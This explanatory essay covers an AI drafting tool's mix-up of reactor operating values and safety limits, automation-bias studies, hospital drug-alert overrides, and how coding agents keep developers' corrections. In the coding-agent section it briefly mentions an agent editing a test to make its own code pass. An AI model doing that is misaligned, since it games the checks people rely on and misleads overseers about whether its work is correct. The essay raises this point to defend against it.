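The instructions that map source material to NRC requirements should be changed so that Gordian calls a value a safety limit only if the source links it to protecting a barrier, not just because the word "maximum" appears. If the source doesn't make this clear, the tool should leave the category blank and ask. The self-check could also test that the highest operating temperature is below the automatic setting and that the setting is below the safety limit. Either mistake would fail this test because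 the draft would give the same number for the operating maximum and the safety limit.

The mapping also depends on which set of rules the applicant uses. Under the NRC's newer Part 53 (also in the eCFR), "operating limits" are values that, if exceeded, could disable a required safety function, so they are much closer to safety limits than to normal operating ranges. A module written for the older rules could map the term incorrectly even with perfect source documents. More changes are likely because the NRC proposed a 553-page overhaul of its licensing rules in July 2026, according to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

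Before anyone uses the revised module, its authors should run a regression test on chapters that experts have already corrected, because a stricter instruction might leave blanks where the old one identified the limits correctly.

The department's near-term plans include a tool for documenting and resolving discrepancies. It would be a good place to store the override, provided that it separates Gordian's mistakes from conflicts between the source documents. If Gordian finds that two source documents give different safety limits, it has worked correctly, and the reactor's designers have to decide which limit is right, because changing a module would only hide the conflict.

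The Department of Energy also plans an AI agent that checks the drafts against NRC guidance, and a rubric that gives Gordian's performance a confidence grade. The agent could catch a missing section, but it might repeat Gordian's misinterpretation of "maximum", especially if both use similar models. A high grade on the cover could encourage experts to check less carefully, and it wouldn't show which of the 208 pages contains the wrong temperature.

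### Who would catch the mistake next

If the applicant's expert misses the error, NRC staff are the next to see it, and they may have less time to check than they used to. A 2025 executive order calls for reviews within 18 months. Dave (2026), in *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews*, contrasts that with about seven years and $500 million for NuScale, an earlier reactor design.

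Dave, of Argonne National Laboratory, analysed more than 1,200 documents from advanced reactor reviews and found that 95% of the exchanges between the NRC and applicants involved no blocking issue. He proposes that AI agents settle those exchanges. This could remove much unnecessary waiting, but someone has to recognise the other 5% in advance. For example, asking whether 900 °C is an operating value or a limit looks like a request for clarification until someone works out the consequences.

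Draft NRC guidance would also let staff adjust how deeply they review parts of a design that the Department of Energy has already examined, according to National Law Review's *The NRC Seeks Public Comment by May 18 on Interim Guidance* (2026). That makes sense for the original analysis but less sense for a number whose meaning changed during the conversion, because the department's approval of a document would not cover an AI's version of it. Gordian's test did not raise this problem because it used a preliminary and incomplete safety analysis, but the department plans a later pilot with approved documents, according to Nuclear News. The NRC says it will still review each application independently, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*.

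Experienced reviewers are the most likely to notice such a change, and the NRC is losing them. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators that 510 employees had left in 16 months, many of them senior experts, while 59 had joined, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*.

### Experiments in which experts followed the machine

In *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (2026), Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute, a research organisation in Washington, brings together the evidence on automation bias for nuclear reviewers. Most of the experiments he cites come from medicine, where researchers can compare a doctor's answer with a known diagnosis.

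In a randomised trial that Jabbour and colleagues published in 2023, clinicians from 13 US states diagnosed patients from written case descriptions. An accurate AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points from the baseline, while a systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. When the biased model also explained its answers, accuracy was still 9.1 points below the baseline, and the improvement from adding explanations was not statistically significant.

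Stein describes the harm as more than three times the benefit. That is true of the smaller benefit (11.3 ÷ 2.9 is about 3.9), but for the larger one the ratio is about 2.6. The figures also allow a rough break-even calculation. Suppose a tool behaves like the accurate model in a share *p* of cases and like the biased one in the rest. The gains and losses cancel out when

2.9 × *p* = 11.3 × (1 − *p*)

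which gives *p* ≈ 80%. With the 4.4-point benefit it is about 72%. So a tool that is usually right can improve average accuracy even though people follow it into errors. For a reactor, though, the average is the wrong thing to look at, since it gives a misread safety limit the same weight as a misspelt valve name.

An older study of electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, found a similar effect. Doctors in training read 57% correctly on their own but 48% when the computer gave them wrong interpretations. Across several studies of decision aids, clinicians who started with the right answer switched to a wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases after consulting the aid.

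In flight simulator experiments, some pilots shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, after saying beforehand that they would not. This is a reason to be cautious about assurances from NRC staff. Nicholas Buggs, the agency's chief enterprise architect, said "we're always validating" in FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI*. He may well be right, but a statement of intent can't establish that staff always validate.

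There is less evidence on language models. In a 2025 randomised trial that Stein cites, doctors used GPT-4 to help assess patients with chest pain. Their accuracy rose from 47% to 65% for one patient group and from 63% to 80% for another. These gains are much larger than those in the 2023 trial and are a good argument for using such tools. They show that doctors accept useful advice from a language model, but testing whether the same doctors would reject bad advice requires giving them some.

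The closest evidence on technical documents comes from the mobile-network study by Dong and colleagues. Doctoral students formed their own judgements first but still changed most of the disputed ones to match GPT-4o's.

### How far this carries over to a licensing review

A doctor in these trials makes one decision about one case. A licensing review takes months, passes through several people and leaves a written record, so there are more chances to catch a mistake. Stein counts these as advantages. The lack of time pressure may matter less than it seems, because the clinicians in the 2023 trial weren't under ordinary clinical time pressure either and still deferred to the biased model.

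Slow review has problems too. A reviewer who has used a reliable tool for two years has made hundreds of checks that found no errors, and learns to see checking as a waste of time. The documents are also too long for anyone to verify every sentence, and people who stop doing a task by hand gradually lose the ability to do it.

Adding reviewers also helps less if they rely on each other. Suppose each of three people has a 70% chance of catching an error. If they check independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 3%. If the second and third don't check because they assume the first has, the chance is 30%. In one experiment Stein cites, teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems the automation had failed to flag.

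The medical results therefore probably indicate the direction of the effect on NRC reviewers, but not its size, such as the 11.3-point fall in accuracy. Stein concedes that there is little direct evidence from nuclear review because the tools are so new. He argues that agencies should measure the effect before reliance becomes routine, which seems right because some of the measurements are cheap.

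### Testing the remedies

For conclusions that matter to safety, Stein recommends that a qualified reviewer form a judgement before seeing the AI's. Seattle's plan reviewers worked in this order during the CivCheck pilot. This order stops the AI from framing the question, but people can still change their minds after seeing its answer. The clinicians who switched from right answers to wrong ones had also answered first, as had Dong's students.

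The early judgement does provide a record. If the expert writes down "operating maximum 750, safety limit 900" and later approves a draft with different numbers, software can flag the difference and prompt the expert for a reason. Doing this for all 208 pages would mean writing the chapter twice. Listing just the safety limits from the source documents might take an afternoon, and mistakes in those numbers are the most serious.

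Planting errors in a draft can test whether reviewers are still checking it. The railway team at CLEARSY planted errors in track data to test its solver, and the same method works on people. Suppose someone hides 20 mistakes in a draft and the reviewers find 14, or 70%. If they also find 7 genuine mistakes, and these are about as hard to find as the planted ones, then the draft probably contained 10 genuine mistakes (7 ÷ 0.7), of which 3 remain.

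With only 20 planted errors, the estimate is imprecise. A 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 48% to 85%, so between one and eight genuine mistakes could remain. The planted errors also have to resemble the AI's real ones. Planting spelling mistakes instead of swapped limits and ranges would overstate how well reviewers catch real errors. Somebody also has to keep a list of the planted errors and remove every one before the document goes to the NRC.

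This method also helps to interpret the other statistics. Stein suggests tracking how often reviewers accept or change the AI's output. Like the agreement figures in Seattle, a fall in the number of changes is ambiguous by itself, but if reviewers still find most of the planted errors, the tool has probably improved.

According to Stein, training with deliberate automation failures reduces automation bias in aviation more than warnings do, though some bias remains. He proposes periodic reviews without AI as the regulatory equivalent. His case is plausible but rests on analogy, since none of the evidence he presents tests manual exercises on people who review documents. The exercises would help veterans maintain their skills, but new employees who have always worked with AI would be learning to review for the first time and would probably need far more than occasional practice.

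Personal responsibility seems to help as well. In experiments on automated decisions, people who felt accountable for their own performance made fewer errors, both in overlooking problems the machine had not flagged and in following it when it was wrong. Having to comply with a procedure gave less protection. A signature on the last page may therefore achieve little unless the person signing expects to explain how they checked the limits.

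### A ban or supervised use

The AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* calls on the US government to prohibit generative AI in nuclear permitting. The institute, which studies the social effects of AI, argues that language models invent facts and overgeneralise scientific conclusions, and that even tiny errors can compromise safety thresholds. It also points out that licensing exists to make operators take responsibility for their risks and demonstrate that they control them.

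Some of its evidence doesn't apply well to Gordian. One study it cites measures answers to short factual questions, whereas Gordian writes from documents that experts supply. The confusion between limits and ranges is better evidence for the institute's position, because it happened in the task the department wants to automate and because a citation doesn't reveal it. The automation-bias experiments strengthen the case because they suggest that experts won't reliably catch such errors. If experts did, the errors would only take time to fix.

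Supporters of supervised use reply that the expert remains in charge. Jackson Harter, a scientist at Idaho National Laboratory, says AI gets "between 70 and 90% of the way there" in Cowboy State Daily's *Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?* (2026). He adds that the expert has to examine the result and is ultimately responsible. He also argues that the time saved on paperwork can go into developing and testing safety measures.

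That is a benefit if the time does go there. But the unfinished 10% to 30%, equivalent to 21 to 62 pages of a 208-page chapter, isn't marked. Because it may be scattered throughout the chapter, the expert can't just write the missing pages and has to read everything with the same suspicion.

A complete ban would also rule out much less risky uses. Bill Gates, the founder of the reactor company TerraPower, told reporters that the company uses AI to check its plans and designs. If engineers finish their own review before an AI looks for contradictions, the AI may find a mistake that everyone missed, though false alarms will waste some time. The danger returns if the engineers review less carefully because they expect the AI to check afterward.

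The disagreement is about how many serious errors remain after experts review an AI draft, compared with a draft written by people, and nobody has published that comparison. Human teams also confuse limits and ranges. The Department of Energy could measure the difference by having some teams write a chapter without AI and others correct Gordian's version, then checking both against the same expert answer key. If the AI-assisted chapters still had more wrong safety limits after review, the department should stop using Gordian to draft the sections that contain those limits, however many weeks it saves.

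## Hospital drug alerts: what years of recorded overrides show

Nuclear regulators have only started to learn how their staff respond to AI, but hospitals have studied overrides of prescribing software for about two decades. In many of these studies, pharmacists and doctors reviewed patients' records to judge whether each override was right.

Most of this software applies rules that people wrote and does not learn from examples, so it is not AI in the current sense. CivCheck also applies fixed rules, but it needs AI to read the drawings first, whereas hospital records mostly store the drug, dose and laboratory results as coded data. Machine learning came later, and the old override records are tempting training data for it.

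### From a blood test to a warning

When a doctor orders a drug, the software compares the order with the patient's record. An allergy rule checks the list of allergies for the drug or a closely related one. An interaction rule checks for a second drug that is risky to take with the first. A dose rule compares the amount with a limit that may depend on age, weight or kidney function.

Metformin, a diabetes drug, leaves the body through the kidneys. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* gives its threshold as a creatinine clearance of 50 mL/min, a measure of how fast the kidneys filter the blood. A common formula estimates it for men:

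clearance = (140 − age) × weight in kg ÷ (72 × blood creatinine in mg/dL)

For a man of 75 who weighs 70 kg and has a creatinine of 1.3, the calculation gives 65 × 70 ÷ 93.6 = 48.6, so the software warns the doctor. If he now weighs 80 kg but nobody has updated the record, the correct figure is 55.6 and the warning is wrong. A doctor who dismisses it for that reason is correcting a factual error.

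The weight might also be right, and the test might have been done during a brief dip below the man's usual clearance. In that case, the software has read everything correctly and the doctor is making an exception, which resembles a waiver except that the doctor doesn't need permission.

In either case the doctor clicks past the warning, and the software may prompt them to pick a reason from a menu or type one. The override lets this one prescription through but doesn't change the rule, so the next patient with a clearance of 48.6 sets off the same alert.

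### How often reviewers agreed with the override

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies. Prescribers' average override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2% of alerts. Reviewers, mostly pharmacists and doctors, checked the stated reasons for overrides against patients' charts and published guidelines, and considered between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate.

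| Type of alert | Share that prescribers overrode | Share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63.4–100% |
| Drug interaction | 56.3–95.6% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–96.8% | 43.9–88.8% |
| Advice for older patients | 2.1–87.1% | 14.3–57% |
| Kidney function | 74.4–97.1% | 27–87.5% |

The findings on allergy warnings are the most consistent. Doctors dismiss many of these warnings, and reviewers usually agree with the doctors, often because the patient has taken the drug before without trouble.

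The interaction row is nearly useless. Its upper figure of 95% is doubtful, because the highest value in the review's list of studies is 84%. Differences between doctors alone also can't explain the wide spread. Two of the studies took place in intensive care units in 2016 and overlapped by several months, yet one found 82% of interaction overrides appropriate and the other found none. The panels that judged the overrides probably used different criteria or looked at different alerts.

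Reviewers within the same study agreed closely, with kappa values of 0.79 to 0.97 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). This doesn't show that their criteria were sensible, because two pharmacists who apply the same strict criteria will agree even if the criteria are poor.

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers 24,849 drug interaction alerts at primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals between 2009 and 2011. Prescribers accepted 40% of them. The researchers took the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, drew eight overrides at random from each, and judged 338 of the 496 (68.2%) appropriate. Among the other 158 overrides, the most common danger was a sharp fall in blood pressure.

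In the kidney study, prescribers overrode 3,221 of 4,120 alerts (78.2%). Reviewers examined 289 of these overrides and considered only 85 (29.4%) appropriate. In most of those 85 cases, the override was appropriate because the patient's clearance had dipped temporarily.

These two override rates are not far apart, at 60% and 78%, but the share of alerts that doctors wrongly dismissed is very different:

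interactions: 60% × 31.8% = 19% of all alerts

kidney function: 78.2% × 70.6% = 55% of all alerts

The first figure is rough because the sample came from the people who overrode alerts most often, and they may have been more careless than their colleagues. Even so, a hospital that looked only at override rates would conclude that its kidney alerts were slightly more annoying than its interaction alerts, and might switch the kidney alerts off.

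These rates usually come from hospital logs, but researchers can also observe prescribers directly. In *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018) observed prescribers on three cardiology wards in an English hospital, who overrode 69% of 199 alerts. Five of the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed also examined harm, and all five linked inappropriate overrides to more of it.

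### 1,000 alerts and 900 overrides

Researchers still treat overridden alerts as software errors. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026) reports that 25% to 66% of its system's alerts were true, depending on their strength. It then assumes that the 49% to 96% override rates in the drug safety literature are close to false alert rates, and concludes that its results compare favourably.

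A hypothetical hospital illustrates the problem. Its software raises 1,000 alerts in a month, and doctors override 900 and accept 100. A panel reviews 90 of the overrides and 50 of the accepted alerts, then scales up the results.

| Panel's finding | In the sample | Estimate for the month |
|---|---|---|
| Overridden: the alert was wrong | 27 of 90 | 270 |
| Overridden: the alert was right, and so was the doctor's exception | 45 of 90 | 450 |
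| Overridden: the alert was right and the doctor should have followed it | 18 of 90 | 180 |
| Accepted: the alert was right | 45 of 50 | 90 |
| Accepted: the alert was wrong | 5 of 50 | 10 |

The software was wrong in 270 + 10 = 280 cases (28%), and the doctors were wrong in 180 + 10 = 190 cases (19%). Neither figure can be calculated from the 90% override rate. At another hospital with 900 overrides, the software might be wrong 800 times.

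The accepted alerts matter because ten patients had a good prescription changed when their doctors followed a wrong alert. The panel sampled one in two of the accepted alerts but only one in ten of the overrides, so it has to scale the groups separately. Adding the samples together without scaling would give 32 wrong alerts out of 140, or 23% instead of 28%. The estimates are also imprecise. The panel found 18 dangerous overrides in a sample of 90, so the true number among all overrides could plausibly be anywhere from about 120 to 260. A review of alerts also can't find prescriptions that should have triggered an alert but didn't.

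*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* sampled both groups for 20 alerts that doctors often override. The study also found that many doctors accepted an alert and then ordered the same drug again, so the logs can understate overrides. It therefore counts an alert as overridden if the same patient gets the identical prescription within 48 hours. If 20 of the 100 accepted alerts in the invented hospital ended this way, the real override rate would be 92%.

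Some alerts are correct but reach the doctor at the wrong time. In an example from *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, a warning about unverified home medicines fires if a physician opens the process before the pharmacist has finished. The warning is accurate, but the physician can do nothing useful with it. A panel that checks only whether the alert was correct would misclassify this override.

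### What doctors choose from a menu and what they type

According to Poly and colleagues, the most common reasons doctors give for overriding an alert are that they will monitor the patient and that the patient has tolerated the drug before. Menus make these reasons easy to count, but someone has to check the chart to learn whether a doctor who chose "will monitor" actually monitored the patient. Nor can we tell from that choice whether the alert rule is sound, since a doctor might choose it for a good alert, a bad one, or just to close the window.

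*User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* reports the reasons doctors chose when overriding an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. The alert fired 1,243 times and doctors overrode it 742 times. They chose "will repeat the blood pressure measurement" 283 times, "will review chart" 188 times and "will discuss with patient" 179 times. The only option for a doctor who thought the advice was wrong was "other", which doctors chose 81 times.

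In the 98 typed comments, doctors gave reasons that the menu did not offer. Some wrote that the patient could not tolerate the drug. Others disagreed with the recommendation or thought a different physician should deal with it.

A better menu of override reasons would help. Some hospitals in the review by Poly and colleagues offered reasons such as "medication list out of date" and "inaccurate warning", which at least separate a mistake in the data from an exception. Menus in several studies also allowed "other" without an explanation, and such a record is useless for repairing the rule.

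One problem with free text is that clinicians write so little of it. For *Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement* (2022), Rubins, McCoy and colleagues collected 623,270 override comments at Mass General Brigham in Boston and Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville between January 2019 and June 2022. Doctors and nurses had commented on less than 2% of the alerts. The study covered the advisories that hospitals build into their record systems, a few of which concern drugs, but excluded standard medication warnings such as those about drug interactions.

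People also misunderstood who would read their comments. Some typed "please discuss with patient" into an alert about a metal implant and an MRI scan, apparently expecting the scanning staff to see it, but nobody forwarded such comments to them. Others typed their passwords, so the hospitals had to add a filter.

### Angry comments as a fault detector

A student researcher at Partners HealthCare in Boston noticed that some override comments expressed strong frustration with the alerts. Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2018), in *Cranky comments*, then checked whether the doctors' complaints were justified. Of the 282 advisory rules that fired during the study, 120 had at least ten comments. The researchers read up to 50 comments for each of those 120 rules and compared them with the patients' charts and the rule's logic.

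They found 62 rules broken and 13 in need of improvement, or 27% of all the rules in use. The true share could be higher because they didn't investigate rules with few comments. But they called a rule broken if it fired contrary to its own logic even once, so some of the 62 may have worked well most of the time.

One rule was supposed to warn if a patient on digoxin, a heart drug that is more dangerous when potassium is low, had a potassium level below 3.0 or had not been tested in 90 days. When the laboratory stored a word such as "hemolyzed" (a damaged sample) instead of a number, the alert fired anyway. A doctor complained, "Inappropriate warning as K [potassium] is 4.3".

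The hospital's team changed the rule so that it fires only for a numeric result below 3.0, and weekly alerts fell from 977 to 474. If that description is complete, the new rule no longer warns about patients without a recent test, and the hospital wanted some of the 503 alerts it lost each week. A regression test using a patient with no recent result would show whether the rule still warns about such patients.

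Another rule recommended a beta blocker, a type of heart drug, to patients who were already taking one, because the software had filed their drug, carvedilol, under a different class. Rubins and colleagues later describe the same omission in a surgical alert, which fired 97% less often after the repair. When rules keep separate lists of drugs, correcting one rule leaves the others unchanged.

Aaron and colleagues also tested ways to pick out faulty rules without reading everything. Twenty rules chosen at random would have included 12 or 13 faulty ones. Ranking the rules by how often people commented did worse, with 8. A list of words and punctuation that suggest annoyance found 16, and a simple machine-learning classifier found 17. The hospital dropped the classifier because it needed much more preparation and found only one more faulty rule than the list. Its staff now read all the comments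 every day, with those that suggest annoyance highlighted.

Comments seem to work best when a rule breaks suddenly. At one of the two hospital groups in the later study, staff wanted a screenshot of an alert about certain antidepressants and anaesthesia, so they set it to fire for every adult. That version went live by accident. Within minutes of the clinics opening, users complained through a feedback link in the alert, and the team fixed the rule within four hours. By then the alert had fired in 2,042 patient encounters. After the repair, it averaged 1.5 a day.

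A complaint may also need a different remedy from the one it suggests. Clinicians kept objecting to a set of sepsis alerts because their patients did not have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team decided that the alerts explained too little and added the vital signs and laboratory values behind each one. Clinicians reportedly liked this better. The explanations make a false alert quicker to dismiss, but they did not reduce how often the alerts fired.

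Mass General Brigham's team spends about an hour each working day on the comments, plus half an hour on cases that need a closer look at the chart.

### Clickbusters

Vanderbilt also asked clinicians to repair the alerts themselves. *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support* (McCoy, Russo and colleagues, 2022) describes the programme, Clickbusters, which ran for two rounds in 2020. The hospital's 419 alerts fired 488,425 times a week, and staff accepted 1.5% of those firings. Most firings didn't interrupt anyone. Of the 42,982 that did, staff accepted 9.1%.

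Doctors, nurses, pharmacists and other staff each chose an alert and took it through ten steps. They reviewed its logic, history and override comments, checked the medical evidence, discussed changes with the people affected, tested the new version and measured the result. Some participants spent two hours and others more than twenty.

Volunteers needed approval to switch off an alert. According to VUMC (2022), the hospital's news service, the programme's sponsors ruled on each recommendation or passed it to the relevant clinical committee. Five of the 24 participants were not certified to edit the system, so informatics staff made their changes for them. McCoy and colleagues report that most proposals went through quickly because they were generally well designed and followed a standard analysis process.

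The participants reviewed 84 alerts. The hospital turned off 10, changed 42 and left 32 alone. Weekly firings fell by 71,227, or about 15%, after adjusting for the general decline in unchanged alerts. VUMC's article describes all 71,227 as interruptive, which is impossible because the hospital started with fewer than 43,000 interruptive alerts a week.

More than half of the reduction (40,813 a week) came from turning off one unnecessary alert about chronic care. The primary care physician who spotted it was among the participants without certification. This is a good argument for asking the people who receive the alerts, but because so much of the reduction came from one alert, another hospital shouldn't expect the same 15%.

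McCoy and colleagues measured how often alerts fired but did not report effects on patients. The programme awarded points and prizes, including a prize for removing the most clicks, and gave more points for work on alerts that people often overrode. Frequent overrides are a reasonable basis for choosing which alerts to review first, but a bad one for choosing which to remove. In the kidney study, they would have led volunteers to alerts that doctors should mostly have obeyed. The committees and the evidence review prevent such alerts from being removed, and the 32 unchanged alerts suggest that they had some effect.

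### Learned models that filter the alerts

Several systems now try to send fewer warnings. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* examines one of them, MedGuard, which uses machine learning to flag prescriptions that don't fit the patient's diagnoses. MedGuard raised alerts for 2.28% of 438,596 prescriptions, and doctors accepted 56.55% of the alerts.

The MedGuard evaluation compares this with the high override rates of rule-based systems. But doctors could accept a MedGuard alert by adding a missing diagnosis to the record without changing the prescription. This is useful for the record, and much easier to agree to than changing a drug. The study also had no comparison group.

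*Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* reports even larger gains for MedAware, another learned system, at Sheba Medical Center in Israel. MedAware produced close to 100 times fewer alerts than the old rules. Its alerts were five times more clinically relevant and led to over eight times as many prescription changes. The last ratio is presumably per alert, in which case the total number of changes fell to roughly 8% of the previous total. The lost changes may have been trivial, but the hospital would have to check before giving up the old rules. In a study at two Boston centres, the existing software would not have raised 68.2% of MedAware's alerts, which is a reason to run the two side by side.

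Other researchers want to remove false alerts by finding evidence in the patient's history that the alert is wrong. For example, a record may list a penicillin allergy even though the patient took amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, last year without a reaction. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes a system that turns such a history into an explicit statement that the patient tolerates the drug. The software can then drop the alert for a reason that a pharmacist can check. The history needs careful reading, because a patient who took an antihistamine at the same time may only have seemed to tolerate the drug. The paper suggests that language models might help to combine the orders with the clinical notes, though nobody had yet shown that they can.

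*Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling* discusses HELIOT, a prototype that combines written descriptions of past reactions with drug data. HELIOT was more accurate than ordinary rules, but it was tested on synthetic patients. The review also considers whether such a system may edit the allergy list. Deleting an allergy affects every later prescription for that patient, whereas hiding an alert affects only one, so a hospital should require more evidence and a named person's approval for the deletion.

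Language models can also help the people who revise alert rules. *Using AI-generated suggestions from ChatGPT to optimize clinical decision support* used seven alerts that Clickbusters participants had already reviewed, so that ChatGPT's suggestions could be compared with human ones. *Why do users override alerts?* uses a language model to summarise override comments. Both approaches leave the revision to a person, which avoids most of the problems with learning directly from overrides.

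### Training on habit

*Learning from Disagreement* (2026) proposes using overrides as training data. When a clinician rejects a recommendation, the system would treat the rejection as a preference for the clinician's own choice, and a reward model, which scores possible recommendations, would learn from many such choices. The proposal is meant for long-term care, where a clinician might follow 200 heart failure patients and see recommendations for them every day. The results become visible over weeks or months, so the system could in principle learn which overrides turned out well.

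Most drug alerts have no such check. In the invented hospital, a model trained to predict overrides could reach 90% accuracy by hiding every alert. A more selective model would still learn from 180 overrides in which the doctor should have followed the advice. If the reviewed sample of kidney alerts was typical, about seven in ten overrides of those alerts would train the model to hide a warning that the doctor needed.

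About half of the training examples from the kidney study would also come from only 7% of the prescribers. These 40 people, out of 584, triggered almost half of the alerts and overrode 90.5% of those alerts.

It is hard to tell from this data whether doctors override alerts out of habit or judgement. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports on 2,361 alerts about patients whose genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. Doctors overrode 845 of 1,412 alerts (60%) when the patient had taken such a painkiller before, but only 37 of 949 (4%) when the patient had not. Some of the doctors who overrode alerts for previous users surely knew that the patient had done well on the drug, while others may have renewed an old prescription without thinking about it. The log records the same click in both cases, so a model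 trained on it would learn not to show alerts for patients already on the drug.

Some systems that suppress alerts learn how each prescriber responds to them. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review, notes that the evidence for these systems comes from single sites. Such a system would show the fewest warnings to the doctors who dismiss the most. In the kidney study, the 25 heaviest overriders dismissed 95% of their alerts, and they are probably the doctors whose prescriptions most need checking.

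Once a model hides an alert, nobody can override or accept it, so the record cannot show that the model was wrong to hide it. *Building the movement*, a web page for a wider Clickbusters campaign, looks forward to AI that learns from clinicians' behaviour and states that clinicians override 96% of alerts. That figure is at the top of the published range, and a model built to lower the override rate could do so without making patients safer.

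A hospital can still use the overrides if it checks them first. Reviewers could label a sample of overridden and accepted alerts from each type, and the model could train on those labels instead of on clinicians' clicks. The hospital could also send a pharmacist a random one in twenty of the alerts the model hides, mixed with ordinary ones so that the pharmacist doesn't know which are which. A clinician interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* said of more serious risks that "having false positives is tolerable". The hospital could show every alert about those risks until a committee has seen the pharmacist's results.

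## Coding agents: keeping a correction after the session ends

A coding agent, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is a language model with tools for searching a project's files, editing code and running programs. It can turn a written requirement into working software, but each session normally starts without the previous conversation, so the agent may repeat a misreading that a developer corrected the day before. Doctors have a similar problem with prescribing software, which gives the same warning for the next patient even after they override it.

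In an invented example, a requirement for a company's customer database reads, "An administrator can delete a customer account." The agent takes "delete" literally and writes code that erases the customer's record. At this company, "delete" has always meant archive, so the account should disappear from the staff's screens but the record should stay in the database because the accountants need the invoices. A person who overrides the agent's reading is therefore correcting it. If the company had never settled what the word meant, the product manager, who owns the requirement, would have to make a ruling.

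### Where someone can overrule the agent

The mistake is easiest to fix before the agent writes any code. The agent could ask whether "delete" means erase or archive, and the product manager could answer in one word. But the agent first has to notice that "delete" is ambiguous.

*SpecBench* (Hamblin, Jayarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar ability by asking agents to find omissions, ambiguities, inconsistencies and mistakes in early design proposals from five open-source projects. The best agent, running GPT-5.4, scored 44.4% against the problems that expert maintainers had raised. The scoring gave credit only for those problems, so some of the agent's other objections may also have been valid. Still, a developer can't assume that an agent that asks no questions has understood the requirement.

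Many agents can also write a plan for the developer to approve. The developer can easily spot a misreading if a ten-line plan says "remove the row from the customers table", but not if it only says "add a delete button".

Some evidence suggests that this intermediate step helps. In *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications*, Gathani, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had models build interactive tools for business questions, such as how a change in marketing spending would affect profit. When the models wrote the code directly, many of the tools looked plausible but answered a different question from the one asked. When the models first wrote a short structured specification, 52.42% of the specifications were correct. Each error belonged to a named part of the specification, so the researchers could target their repairs, which raised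 the share of correct specifications to 80.42%.

The next step is code review, in which a developer reads the changes before they become part of the project. The reviewer can catch the line that erases the record if they know the company's convention and are still reading carefully after several hundred lines.

The last check is an acceptance test, a program that uses the new feature and compares the result with the requirement. It applies the same check every time, but whoever writes it must understand the requirement correctly. If the agent misreads the requirement and writes both the code and the test, both will probably contain the same mistake.

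### From a chat message to a test

If the developer catches the mistake in code review and types "delete means archive here" into the chat, the agent rewrites the code and follows the correction for the rest of the session. The next session starts without the correction unless someone saves it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems with long-term memory, notes that coding agents lose a project's conventions between sessions and repeat known mistakes.

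The developer can save the correction in the project's instruction file, often called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent loads at the start of every session. The entry might read: "'Delete a customer' means archive. Hide the account but keep the record, because the accountants need the invoices. If a customer has a legal right to erasure, ask the product manager."

Once the correction is in the file, it also reaches colleagues who use an agent on the same project. It makes the right reading more likely but doesn't guarantee it, because the file is just more text for the model to take into account. A formula in Amazon's rule-extraction tool, by contrast, applies every time the solver runs. The company that makes the model could train it to behave differently, but other customers may want it to take "delete" literally.

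A test constrains the agent more firmly. It could create a customer with an invoice, delete the account, and check that the account no longer appears in the list but the record and the invoice remain. If the project blocks any change that fails its tests, a change that makes this feature erase the record can't be merged. The project also has to stop the agent from editing the test to make it pass, for instance by requiring a person to approve any edit to the test.

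The test only covers the feature it runs, so an agent could still erase customers in a new bulk clean-up tool. To prevent that, the developer could withdraw the program's permission to remove rows from the customer table. Any code that followed the literal reading would then fail, and a person would handle the rare legal erasures separately.

### Rules for looking after the rules

George Andrikopoulos, an independent researcher with thirty years' experience as a systems engineer, thinks developers have enough places to store corrections but lack the discipline to manage them. *Tuning the Stochastic Machine* (Andrikopoulos, 2026) compares a correction made only in chat to a setting changed on a running computer, which is lost when the computer restarts.

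He wants every stored rule to include its date, the incident that prompted it and the reason for it. If the company later moves its invoices to another system, a developer who finds the archive rule can see that the reason no longer applies. If the reason weren't recorded, the developer might keep the rule forever just in case.

He also wants teams to check whether corrected mistakes recur. If an agent erases a customer record despite the rule, the team should strengthen the existing rule instead of adding a second one. Two versions of a rule can come to contradict each other, and the conflict produces no error message. The agent may follow one version on some days and the other on others.

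Old rules also need removing because each one takes up some of the model's attention. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) cites benchmarks in which models followed instructions less reliably as their input grew longer. Andrikopoulos therefore proposes a regular review with a list of rules to cut.

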